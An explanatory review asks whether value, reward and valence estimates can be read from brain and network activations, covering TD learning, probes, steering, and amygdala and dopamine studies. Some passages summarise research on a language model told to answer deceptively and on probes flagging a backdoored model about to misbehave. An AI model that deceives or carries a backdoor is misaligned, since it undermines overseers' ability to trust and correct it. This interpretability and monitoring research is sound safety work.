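# Can value and reward estimates be read reliably from model activations?

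## What value, reward and valence are, and what it means to read them

Animals, game-playing programs and language models all learn from good and bad outcomes, and many have internal signals that track how well things are going or are likely to go. Neuroscientists have looked for such signals in brains for decades, and machine learning researchers now look for them in artificial neural networks, where every internal number can be inspected. If a system stores an estimate of how good its situation is, can an outsider read it, and would it reveal what the system is trying to achieve? The second question matters most to people who work on AI safety. A developer who could read a model's estimate of success might notice it rising when it shouldn't, perhaps before the model did any harm.

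Part of the difficulty is that a reported "reward signal" in a brain or a network can be any of several quantities, which diverge as soon as something unexpected happens.

### Reward, value and prediction error

Reward is the score that the environment or the training process gives for an outcome: a drop of juice, points in a game, a mark from a grader. A value estimate is the system's internal prediction of the reward still to come. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, the value of a state s is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

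V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after that, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly rewards count for less the further away they are.

Take a corridor with three positions, s0, s1 and s2, and an exit after s2 that pays 10. Nothing else pays anything. With γ = 0.9, the value of s2 is 10, because the payment comes on the next step. The value of s1 is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of s0 is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An agent standing at s1 has received no reward at all, yet if it has learned the corridor well its value estimate is 9. (A real agent holds only an approximation to these figures, and the approximation is what a researcher would find inside it.)

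Prediction error is the change in expected reward when something turns out better or worse than expected. The standard version, the temporal difference (TD) error, compares value estimates at neighbouring moments:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state the agent has just left, s′ the state it has just entered, and r the reward it collected on the way. On an ordinary walk down the corridor the error is zero at every step. Moving from s0 to s1 gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and even the payment at the exit gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, because the agent fully expected it. Now suppose that on reaching s1 the agent meets a sign announcing that the exit pays only 5 today. The value of s1 halves to 4.5, and the error is 0.9 × 4.5 − 8.1 = −4.05. One step later the error is back at zero, while the value estimate stays at half its usual level for the rest of the walk.

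Learning algorithms use the error to correct earlier estimates. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) explains that if value rises suddenly but predictably, the states before the rise were undervalued. Some algorithms assign values to actions instead of states. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and the value of the best next action replaces V(s′), as in the model that *Effort and substance use* applies to tobacco users' choices.

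The formula became famous outside computer science because of dopamine. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in macaques behaved much as δ does. The neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not change their firing for a fully expected reward. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) put the share of recorded neurons that behaved this way at 55 to 80%.

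Even so, value and error are hard to tell apart in a recording. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that helps process reward, rises as an animal approaches a reward it expects. The corridor's values also rise (8.1, 9, 10) but its errors do not, so the increase in dopamine looks like value. But Dudhabhate and Costa point out that the error formula also produces a rise if value increases steeply enough close to the goal. Researchers still disagree about which interpretation is right.

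### Valence, salience, goals and utility

Valence is whether something registers as good or bad, as distinct from how intense or important it is. That importance is called salience, which *TEVSER* (2026), a theory paper about how self-representations evolve, defines as the degree to which a stimulus stands out and demands attention, whatever its immediate value.

Suppose the sign at s1 in the corridor sometimes announces 15 instead of 5. The value of s1 is then 13.5, and the error on reaching it is 0.9 × 13.5 − 8.1 = +4.05, equal in size to the error for the bad sign and opposite in direction. A brain cell that responds equally to both signs tracks salience, while a cell whose activity rises for one and falls for the other may track valence. An experiment needs to show both signs to tell these cells apart.

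The word "negative" can also mislead. At the bad sign, the error is negative, but the exit still gives a reward of 5 and the value is still positive. One researcher could therefore label this moment bad and another could label it good, and both could train a successful read-out on their labels.

A goal is the outcome that a system's behaviour keeps bringing about when circumstances change. If the exit has a green door, an agent that pursues the payment and an agent that pursues green doors can have the same value estimates at every point in the corridor. To tell them apart, researchers have to move the payment behind a different door and watch where each agent walks. Utility is a number that researchers fit to a system's choices so that preferred options score higher. It summarises behaviour, so they can compute it even for a system that stores no such number.

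In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against defining a trained system's goal as its reward. On his account, reward mostly acts on a network by reshaping it during training, and what the network ends up pursuing is a separate matter. He reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the essay's example, such an agent would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. His claim covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from reward and do not plan with a model of the world. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* asks for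 proofs or experiments that would settle which algorithms this is true of.

Some philosophers define desire in terms of reward. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2025) starts from Arpaly and Schroeder's view that to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. This view fits animals, which never stop learning, better than it fits a language model whose weights stay fixed after training.

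### Whether valence describes or commands

Philosophers also disagree about what valence is, and the answer affects what a read-out of it could get right. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) defends evaluativism, the view that valence represents adaptive value. On this view, valence registers how good or bad something is for the organism, in degrees and without concepts, much as a creature with no concept of number can have a rough sense of number. The rival view, imperativism, comes from Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward, who hold that pleasure is the command "more of this!" and unpleasantness the command "less of this!", where "this" is the experience itself.

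Carruthers argues that valence ranks imagined options when an animal decides, drives learning when an outcome feels better or worse than expected, and attracts attention. It can do these things usefully only because it carries information about value. On the leading theories of mental representation, it therefore represents value, and imperativists have to show that it also contains a command. Carruthers also notes that people look at gruesome accidents even though the sight is deeply unpleasant. If the unpleasantness were an instruction to have less of the experience, they ought to look away. A signal that something very bad is present would instead attract their attention.

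Barlassina and Hayward reply that a mood such as depression can feel bad without being about anything in particular, which seems to leave nothing for the valence to evaluate. Carruthers answers that the world in general seems flat to a depressed person, and that this flatness then seems bad. He can consistently say this, but it lets almost anything count as the object of evaluation, which makes the theory harder to refute.

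If Carruthers is right, a valence signal can be accurate or mistaken, and researchers can check a read-out against how good the situation was. If valence is instead a pure command, it has no accuracy to check, so the evidence would have to come from what the system does next. Carruthers also allows that valence can be unconscious, so a successful read-out would not by itself show that anything feels good or bad.

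### How researchers get a number out of a network

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. Each layer, or stage of processing, produces a long list of them, and each position in the list is called a unit (or, in many papers, a neuron). A direction is a weighted combination of units. To read it, a researcher multiplies each unit's activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is called the projection. With activations of 2, 1 and 4 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 1, the projection is 1 − 1 + 4 = 4. Directions matter because they can represent a variable whether it has one unit that responds to little else (dedicated coding) or is spread across many units that also respond to other things (mixed selectivity).

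A probe is a small model trained to predict a variable from activations. To fit a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on inputs for which the variable's value is known, records the activations h, and chooses weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is as close as possible to that value. A cruder method also often works. The researcher averages the activations separately over good cases and bad cases, then uses the difference between the two averages as the direction w.

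Steering adds a direction v to the activations h while the network is running, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The researcher then looks for a change in behaviour. Ablation switches off chosen units, or removes the part of the activations that lies along a direction, to see what stops working. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the formula for removing a direction w as h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. This makes the projection onto w exactly zero and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged.

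### Readable information and used information

A probe that predicts value well shows that the activations contain information about value, but not that the network uses it. In the corridor, position alone determines value on an ordinary day, so the activations of any network that tracks its position contain enough information to predict the values 8.1, 9 and 10, whether or not the network estimates reward.

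Researchers took some time to recognize this. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that people often took a good score to mean that a representation was of high quality or its information easy to extract, and a poor score to mean that the information was absent. The second inference is also weak. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that the information may be present in a form the probe cannot fit.

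Another worry is that the probe, which is trained on the correct answers, may learn the task itself rather than read out what the network has already represented. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its score from the real one. A probe that reaches 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones is very weak evidence that the network encodes the property. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate since then, including a dispute over whether probes should be simple. Pimentel and colleagues argued, correctly, that a more powerful probe gives a better estimate of how much information is in the activations. For value read-outs, however, it matters more whether the rest of the network could easily extract the signal, and a simple probe is a better test of that.

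Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, directly measured the gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, to judge factual statements deceptively, and used a probe to read truth from its activations. They then broke the activations into components called features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

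When they then switched off features that ranked high on both lists, 13 to 27% of the model's answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Much of what the probe picked up therefore had little to do with the model's answers, though removing the probe-only features still flipped more answers than removing random ones.

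The mismatch between what a probe can read and what affects the model's output can go in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision models that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the image patches that contained objects, but swapping those patches' activations between images had little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the activations of the same patches did affect the answer, but the probe could barely read the count from them.

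A signal that is merely readable can still be useful. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detect when a deliberately backdoored language model is about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a read-out ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A reliable correlation is enough for an alarm, but a claim about what drives a system's behaviour, such as a claim about its goal, needs more evidence.

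### Four tests for a read-out

Published read-outs use such different methods that it helps to judge each by the same four requirements. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a study of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The study looks in the model's activations for task progress, defined as the fraction of the task's duration still remaining. Task progress is closely related to value, since less time remaining means a nearer payoff.

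1. **Prediction: the read-out predicts the variable on new cases.** A linear probe on an early layer recovered progress with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

2. **Rivals: it beats simple rival explanations.** The robot team checked that their probes did far better on real labels than on shuffled ones, which argues against memorisation. Then they changed the instruction, so that a robot reaching for a pear had supposedly been told to fetch an apple. Progress on the apple task should have been nil, but the reading hardly moved. The probe had probably been relying on the images alone. Retraining on examples with swapped instructions fixed this, at the price of an R² of 0.33. For value the usual rivals are position, elapsed time and salience, and a random direction makes a useful baseline.

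3. **Intervention: changing it changes behaviour as expected.** Bhardwaj and colleagues steered the model by adding progress at the earliest layer. Readings at later layers stayed where they were, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is readable but not steerable. That may be too strong, because they pushed only at the layer whose probe had failed the instruction swap, and so may have pushed on the wrong thing.

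4. **Transfer: it still works in situations unlike those it was fitted on.** Here the robot probe did well. It carried over to tasks outside its training set, and it could flag a stalled run by comparing the predicted time remaining with the clock.

The intervention test is the easiest to misjudge. "As expected" has to mean a direction of change that the researcher named beforehand. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 shared features, 86 of 800 answers went from true to false and only 4 went the other way. Counting flips alone would have hidden that the model had shifted towards answering "false" rather than become more honest. Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to compare the result with removing random components of the same size, and to check that behaviours that should stay the same do so. A null result is weak evidence too, since the network may hold a second copy of the information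 that the ablation missed. Still, *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of a gambling-related effect in language models, rightly treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

Transfer matters most for safety, because the situations that worry people are the ones nobody could supply as training examples. A probe fitted on ordinary walks down the corridor might be reading position instead of value. If so, it would still output 9 at s1 on the day of the bad sign, while a probe that reads value would output 4.5. Steering directions have the same weakness, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found for one task or model may fail on another.

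All four tests require knowing the right answer. For value this is often possible. Anyone who knows the corridor can calculate the values 8.1, 9 and 10 and train a probe on them. The right answer is harder to establish for goals. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers observes that probing suits belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals, because training the probe would require independent information about what the goals are. A developer who suspects that a model has the wrong goal does not have that information.

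## Brain evidence for cells dedicated to good or bad outcomes

Neuroscientists who study valence in animals know whether each outcome is good or bad, because they deliver the juice and the shocks themselves. If some brain cells responded to good outcomes and little else, researchers could read valence by finding those cells and recording from them. Much of the evidence for such cells comes from the basolateral amygdala, a small region deep in each side of the brain. It receives input from several senses and connects to regions involved in reward seeking and fear.

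Researchers call a cell dedicated to good or bad outcomes on at least four grounds. The cell may respond differently to good and bad things. Its fibres may run to a region associated with reward or with fear. It may carry a genetic marker that neighbouring cells lack. Or switching it on may make the animal approach or avoid something. These four criteria often don't all identify the same cells.

### Cells that respond to value

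Paton, Belova and colleagues (2006), in *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli*, showed two monkeys a set of abstract pictures, one followed by a drink and another by a puff of air to the face. Once the monkeys had learned to lick before the drink and shut their eyes before the puff, the researchers swapped the outcomes without warning. A cell that responds only to a picture's appearance should respond the same way after the swap, while a cell that tracks the picture's value should change its response.

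Of 196 amygdala cells, 100 changed their activity with the picture's value. Of these, 61 fired more when the picture predicted the drink and 39 when it predicted the puff. In one example cell, the picture's value explained 65% of the variation in activity and its identity only 8%. On average, the cells' activity switched at about the same trial as the monkeys' licking and blinking.

The same laboratory found both kinds of cell in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for choice. In their review *Complexity and Competition in Appetitive and Aversive Neural Circuits*, Barberini, Morrison and colleagues (2012) report that cells in both regions gave graded responses to pictures predicting a large drink, a small drink and a puff of air. A cell that registered only the feel of the air would not distinguish the two drinks. Many cells also tracked value consistently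 from the start of a trial to its outcome, so the group suggested that these cells represent the overall value of the animal's situation. This is close to V(s), the value estimate in reinforcement learning.

The cells' responses to the outcomes themselves fit this picture less well. Of the 61 positive cells, 34 fired more when the air-puff arrived and 23 when the drink did (some cells reacted to both). Paton and colleagues infer that value cells receive information about both kinds of outcome, which seems right. But "positive" then describes the cell's response to a prediction, and someone who recorded the same cell during the puff could easily get its sign wrong.

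The picture experiment was also limited to one good outcome and one bad one, so a cell could distinguish the drink from the puff without representing good and bad in general. Shabel, Schairer and colleagues (2011), in *Similar Neural Activity during Fear and Disgust in the Rat Basolateral Amygdala*, addressed this by comparing two different bad experiences with a good one. Seven rats heard a tone that predicted a shock, and received both a fluid that disgusted them and a fluid they liked. For four of the rats the disgusting fluid was salty and the pleasant one sweet, and for the other three it was the reverse. The researchers had created the disgust by pairing the fluid with a drug that causes nausea, so taste alone could not explain the result.

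If the cells track valence, their activity during fear should be more like their activity during disgust than during pleasure. Among the 84 cells (of 229) that responded to the fear tone, the average difference in activity was 0.47 between fear and disgust and 0.52 between fear and pleasure. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. The researchers then removed 22 cells whose activity changed in the same direction for all three experiences, reasoning that these probably tracked arousal. In the remaining 62 cells, the differences were 0.46 and 0.55, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time.

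Removing those cells is defensible, because a cell that responds the same way to everything important looks like a salience cell, and the rule applies equally to both comparisons. But the paper introduces the rule only after reporting that the full comparison was not significant, so the result needs to be replicated in new cells before it can count as strong evidence.

Grosso, Cambiaghi and colleagues (2015), in *The higher order auditory cortex is involved in the assignment of affective value*, labelled active cells instead of recording from them. An active cell switches on certain genes, whose traces appear at different times. Traces of one gene, Arc, appear in the cell's nucleus within 5 to 8 minutes of the event, and traces of another, Homer 1a, appear after about 25 to 30 minutes. If a rat has two experiences about 20 minutes apart, a researcher who examines its brain straight after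 the second can tell which cells were active in the first, the second or both.

In the lateral amygdala, more cells carried a single label and fewer carried both when one sound had predicted food and the other a shock than when both sounds had predicted the same thing. Each group had only four to six rats. The division also appeared when rats received chocolate pellets and then shocks, without any sounds. Like the experiment with pictures, this one can't distinguish "good cells" and "bad cells" from "food cells" and "shock cells", because either pair would produce the same labels.

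The group found stronger evidence in Te2, a part of the auditory cortex. A stronger shock did not change the share of Te2 cells that responded to only one sound, which is evidence against salience as the explanation. The researchers also killed the cells that had been most active while rats recalled a fear memory. The rats lost that memory but still remembered that another sound meant food. When the researchers instead killed the cells most active during recall of the food memory, the rats lost that memory and kept the fear. Such a clean separation is surprising because most active cells in Te2 responded to both sounds. One possible reason is that the method kills only strongly active cells, which may be more selective.

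### Sorting cells by wiring and by genes

Paton and colleagues found positive and negative cells scattered through the amygdala with no clear clustering. The rest of the brain might still distinguish them by where their fibres go. Namburi, Beyeler and colleagues tested this in mice in *A circuit mechanism for differentiating positive and negative associations* (2015). They injected fluorescent beads into either the nucleus accumbens or the centromedial amygdala, which helps produce fear responses. The beads travelled back along the fibres and marked the basolateral amygdala cells that project there.

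In mice that had learned that a tone predicted a shock, inputs to centromedial-projecting cells were stronger, and inputs to accumbens-projecting cells were weaker, than in mice that had received unpaired tones and shocks. Mice that had learned that a tone predicted sugar showed the opposite changes. Each comparison used roughly ten cells per group, measured in brain slices.

The team then used optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that light can switch them on or off. Mice poked their noses into a port to have their accumbens-projecting cells stimulated. Mice avoided the side of a box where light stimulated their centromedial-projecting cells. Silencing the centromedial-projecting cells during training impaired fear learning and improved reward learning.

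These results come from using light to switch on a whole group of cells at once. In normal activity, the cells in a group behave much less uniformly. In *Divergent Routing of Positive and Negative Information from the Amygdala during Memory Retrieval*, Beyeler, Namburi and colleagues (2016) recorded 1,626 basolateral cells in 21 mice that had learned to associate one tone with sugar and another with bitter quinine. Half the cells responded to at least one tone, and most of those responded to only one. Only 12 of the 1,626 cells were excited by one tone and inhibited by the other.

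The researchers identified where 110 of the cells projected by flashing light and timing the responses. They counted a cell as positive if the sugar tone excited it or the quinine tone inhibited it, and as negative in the reverse cases. Of the valence-coding cells that projected to the accumbens, 12 of 15 were positive, compared with 4 of 13 that projected to the central amygdala and 51% in the region as a whole. Where a cell projects therefore affects how likely it is to be positive, but with samples this small it is hard to say by how much. Stimulating a projection can still appear to have a clearly positive or negative effect, because the light drives both the majority and the minority of its cells and the mouse's behaviour reflects the net effect.

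In 2016, researchers searching for genetic markers reported a much cleaner division. They compared gene activity in basolateral cells from male mice that had just received shocks and male mice that had just met a female, and chose one marker from each comparison. About 60% of the cells they counted carried the first marker, Rspo2, 39% carried the second, Ppp1r1b, and fewer than 1% carried both. Together the two markers covered nearly all of the region's excitatory cells, with Rspo2 mostly at the front and Ppp1r1b mostly at the back.

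Silencing the Rspo2 cells during shocks reduced freezing, the usual sign of fear in mice, but did not impair reward learning. Silencing the Ppp1r1b cells reduced reward seeking but not freezing. Mice froze in a harmless box when light activated their Rspo2 cells, and they worked to have their Ppp1r1b cells activated. The two groups also inhibited each other. All 12 connections tested in each direction were inhibitory, and a few were also excitatory. Hagihara and Lüthi (2024), in *Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters*, describe a similar arrangement in two other groups of amygdala cells, which inhibit each other and have opposite response preferences among frightening stimuli.

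This is probably the strongest single case for dedicated valence cells, since the cells' responses, genes and stimulation effects all agree, but their wiring does not fit. When the researchers traced fibres to the lateral and medial parts of the central amygdala, 94% of the cells that projected there carried Ppp1r1b, the positive marker. Yet Namburi and colleagues had found that mice avoid stimulation of cells projecting to the centromedial amygdala. Genes and wiring therefore indicate opposite valences for a cell on this pathway. The targets are small and close together, so the two teams may have labelled somewhat different cells, but nobody could safely infer valence from the pathway alone.

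Later work also complicated the genetic labels. In *Genetically- and spatially-defined basolateral amygdala neurons control food consumption and social interaction*, Lim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted the region's excitatory cells into 11 clusters by gene activity and tested three markers. Cells with the marker Lypd1 behaved as a positive group, in that hungry mice ate more when light activated these cells and less when light silenced them. Activating Rspo2 cells made mice eat less, as expected of a negative group, but silencing them did not make mice eat more.

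Cells with the third marker, Etv1, were active both during shocks and near another mouse. When the researchers recorded the same Etv1 cells in both situations, 44% were more active in both. About 40% would be expected if the two responses were unrelated, since about 60% of the cells were more active near the other mouse and 66% during shocks (0.60 × 0.66). The two responses were significantly but weakly correlated. The group as a whole clearly does not fit a good-or-bad label, even if individual cells might. The groups with cleaner labels are not uniform either, since shocks excited 29% of the "positive" Lypd1 cells. The Rspo2 and Etv1 markers also overlap heavily at the front of the region, so the "negative" group from 2016 must include many cells of the mixed Etv1 type.

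A cell's group may not be fixed. In *Basolateral amygdala neurons await oscillatory recruitment into valence-relevant ensembles*, Amaya, He and colleagues (2026) used light to drive rhythmic activity in the region and found that different frequencies recruited different subsets of its main cells. If natural rhythms do the same, a researcher could not tell from genes and wiring alone what a cell is signalling at a given moment.

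### Dopamine cells and prediction error

Dopamine cells are a different kind of candidate because, on the 1997 account by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, they are dedicated to prediction error. That account originally treated the cells as nearly identical, all comparing the reward with the same expectation. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues argued in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that the expectation differs from cell to cell. They reanalysed recordings of about 40 dopamine cells in mice that received one of seven drink sizes at random. Each cell had a reversal point, a drink size below which its firing dropped and above which it rose, and these points differed consistently between cells.

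Dabney and colleagues explain this by supposing that cells weigh good and bad surprises differently. For a single payment r, a cell with expectation V has the error δ = r − V, and its expectation changes by

α⁺δ if δ is positive, and α⁻δ if δ is negative,

where α⁺ and α⁻ are the learning rates for good and bad surprises. Suppose the payment is 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the rates are equal, V settles at the average, 5. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, V settles at 7.5, because there the upward push (3 × 2.5) balances the downward push (1 × 7.5). With the ratio reversed, V settles at 2.5. The first of these lopsided cells is optimistic and the second pessimistic, and between them a whole population can represent the spread of possible rewards as well as the average.

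The sign of a single cell's response is therefore ambiguous as a read-out. If a payment of 5 arrives, the pessimistic cell signals +2.5 and the optimistic cell signals −2.5. Each signal is accurate relative to that cell's own baseline, so a researcher who recorded only one cell could not tell whether the animal as a whole had done better or worse than expected.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the error account itself. They proposed that dopamine helps animals learn backwards, from a reward to whatever tended to precede it. In one test, they gave mice sugar at random times. The dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience, whereas a simple error account predicts that it should hold steady or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that setting.

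Lechen Qian and colleagues replied in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They trained mice on a cue that predicted a reward, then gave extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the original cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a second cue preceded them. The backward-looking model could not reproduce this difference, because the extra rewards weaken the link from reward back to the original cue in both cases. A temporal difference model could, if it represented the waiting time between trials appropriately.

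The model's predictions depend on what the researcher assumes the animal treats as a separate state, so the error account can be adjusted to fit some results that would otherwise count against it. Qian and colleagues partly answer this worry by showing that artificial networks trained on the task develop suitable states without a researcher specifying them. The error account looks like the better description for now, but researchers can treat a dopamine recording as an estimate of error only once they have settled what the animal was expecting.

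### Value cells in the frontal cortex

Some cells in the frontal cortex seem to encode value itself. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded 931 cells while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The choices put both juices on a common scale. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, then a drop of A is worth three of B to that monkey. Utility in this sense is a number fitted to choices.

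Some cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and some tracked only which juice it chose. A chosen-value cell would respond equally to one drop of A and three drops of B, although the juices differ in taste and amount. The cells' responses did not depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes. These results rule out several simple alternatives, but they don't rule out that the cells tracked salience, or how important an outcome is. All the outcomes were good, and a more valuable juice is also more important, so a cell that tracked salience would have responded in much the same way.

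Researchers who start with a list of variables may also find cells to match it. Junya Hirokawa and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019). They recorded several hundred orbitofrontal cells in rats that judged odours for rewards of different sizes, then grouped the cells by the shape of their responses, without specifying any variables in advance. The cells fell into distinct groups, and each group's profile matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision.

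The group also found that cells projecting to the striatum, a region involved in selecting actions, carried one variable, the integrated value of the choice, and continued to carry it over time. Unlike in the amygdala, the response and wiring criteria agree here. The result directly challenges the view that frontal cells respond to jumbled mixtures of variables, but it comes from a single task, and cells that form a distinct group in one task might not do so in another.

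### Approach and avoidance without valence coding

These criteria don't specify how general a cell's response has to be. Mohanta and Tye (2025), in *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence across the brain*, set out two minimum requirements for calling a single cell valence-coding. It must respond differently to positive and negative stimuli, and the difference must be separable from features such as the sense involved. A cell that only distinguishes taste from smell will separate sugar from a female's odour just as well as from a predator's. A valence cell should respond similarly to sugar and the female's odour, and differently to the predator's.

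By this standard, most of the amygdala cells that Beyeler and colleagues counted have not been shown to signal whether an outcome is good or bad. The experiment used two tastes and two tones, so a difference between senses can't explain the responses. But a cell that responds only to the sugar tone might be signalling sugar rather than a good outcome. Testing this would require a second, unrelated reward.

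Stimulating cells can't settle whether they are dedicated to good or bad outcomes either. Mohanta and Tye cite a 2025 study by James Howe and colleagues of the cortical amygdala, which receives input from the smell system. Stimulating cells towards the front of this region made mice avoid a place, and stimulating cells towards the back attracted them. But the cells' recorded responses to odours represented which odour was present, not whether it was good or bad.

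The two findings are compatible if each odour affects behaviour through its own cells. For example, one set of cells might respond to peanut oil and another to the odour of a female, with both sets connected to circuits for approach. Stimulating either set would attract the mouse. But recording the peanut oil cells would not show how the mouse will react to the female's odour, or to any attractive odour it has never smelled. A read-out built on those cells would therefore pass the intervention test from the previous section but fail the transfer test.

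Beyeler and colleagues found 21 valence-coding cells on the pathway from the basolateral amygdala to the ventral hippocampus, split almost evenly between 9 positive and 12 negative. They might have expected the cells to favour bad outcomes, because earlier experiments had shown that stimulating this pathway's fibres in the ventral hippocampus makes mice more anxious. The pathway may deal with innate anxiety rather than learned predictions, or stimulation may produce anxiety through a mechanism that has little to do with what the cells normally signal.

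Jeremy Biane and colleagues got a more thorough negative result in the ventral hippocampus in 2025. Across six experiments, including one that made a liked taste unpleasant, they found no group of cells from which they could read valence better than chance. The cells represented particular stimuli instead. Mohanta and Tye point out that the region is still involved in fear and anxiety, and they expect most circuits that handle good and bad things to connect stimulus to response in this more direct way. They don't expect single cells that meet their two requirements to be common anywhere in the brain.

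## Brain evidence for valence carried by mixed populations

A brain region can carry valence in the joint activity of many cells, even if few of them signal good or bad on their own. This can happen through mixed selectivity, where each cell also responds to other things. A researcher who examines the cells one at a time can miss a signal that a simple sum of their activity would recover.

### How a sum recovers what no single cell signals

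The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for four of an animal's cells. The animal hears sounds and sees pictures, some of which predict something good and others something bad.

| | Cell A | Cell B | A + B | Cell C | Cell D | C + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sound | 11 | 5 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Good picture | 5 | 11 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Bad sound | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
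| Bad picture | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cell A fires at 7 for a bad sound but only 5 for a good picture, so no threshold on its rate separates good from bad. Cell B has the same problem with sounds and pictures swapped. But A + B is 16 for anything good and 8 for anything bad, because switching from sound to picture lowers A by as much as it raises B. Cell C fires only for good sounds and cell D only for good pictures, so neither alone separates good from bad, but C + D does.

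A and B mix their variables linearly, so a good outcome adds 4 spikes whether a sound or a picture announces it. C and D mix them nonlinearly. For example, valence changes C's firing rate for sounds but not for pictures.

Nonlinear mixing lets a weighted sum pick out combinations too. Suppose the animal should press a lever only for a good sound or a bad picture. No weighted sum of A and B can separate these two cases from the other two. Each cell's rates add up to 12 across the "press" cases and 12 across the others, so any weighted sum has the same total for both pairs and can't be higher for both cases in one pair than for both in the other. Adding C makes the separation possible, since 4.8C − 5A − B is −12 for both "press" cases and −36 for both of the others.

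*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) looked for this kind of mixing in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many cells responded to combinations of the task's features. The researchers could still read a feature from the population after removing individual cells' selectivity for it from the data. When the monkeys made mistakes, the population supported fewer such combinations, which suggests that the monkeys were using them.

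Researchers disagree about how common each kind of mixing is. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* treats linear mixing as marginal, while the monkey study *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in either of the two cortical areas it examined. Either kind is enough for reading valence when a researcher has already recorded responses to the stimuli, but the difference matters when the stimuli are new.

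### Mixed cells in the amygdala

In *Multidimensional Neural Selectivity in the Primate Amygdala*, Putnam and Gothard (2019) showed two monkeys pairs of videos of either unfamiliar monkeys or objects. The monkeys chose one video from each pair and earned eight, three or no drops of juice, depending on which monkey or object they chose. The researchers tested 308 amygdala cells for responses to task events (such as the start cue), the difference between monkeys and objects, particular individuals, and faces or eyes.

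In the study, 255 cells responded to at least one of the four, and 170 responded to more than one. Only 38 cells (12%) tracked the amount of juice without also distinguishing monkeys from objects. Another 66 (21%) responded to combinations, such as the three-drop monkey and the eight-drop object.

Mixed selectivity was rare by the strictest definition, though. Only 11 cells (3.6%) showed an interaction, meaning that the effect of juice depended on whether the monkey was looking at a monkey or an object, with no overall effect of either variable. This definition is probably too narrow for reading value. It excludes another 51 cells that had an overall effect as well as an interaction. Cells C and D from the table would fall in this group, because each fires more on average for good things than for bad. In total, 62 cells (20%) showed some nonlinear mixing of the two variables.

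Twelve cells met all four criteria, more than expected if the criteria were independent, and Putnam and Gothard infer that responding to many things may be a defining feature of amygdala cells. But more cells than expected also met none of the criteria. Pooling cells from two different monkeys could produce both results. Task events changed the firing of 27% of cells in one monkey and 74% in the other, so cells from the second monkey were more likely to meet several criteria and cells from the first were more likely to meet none.

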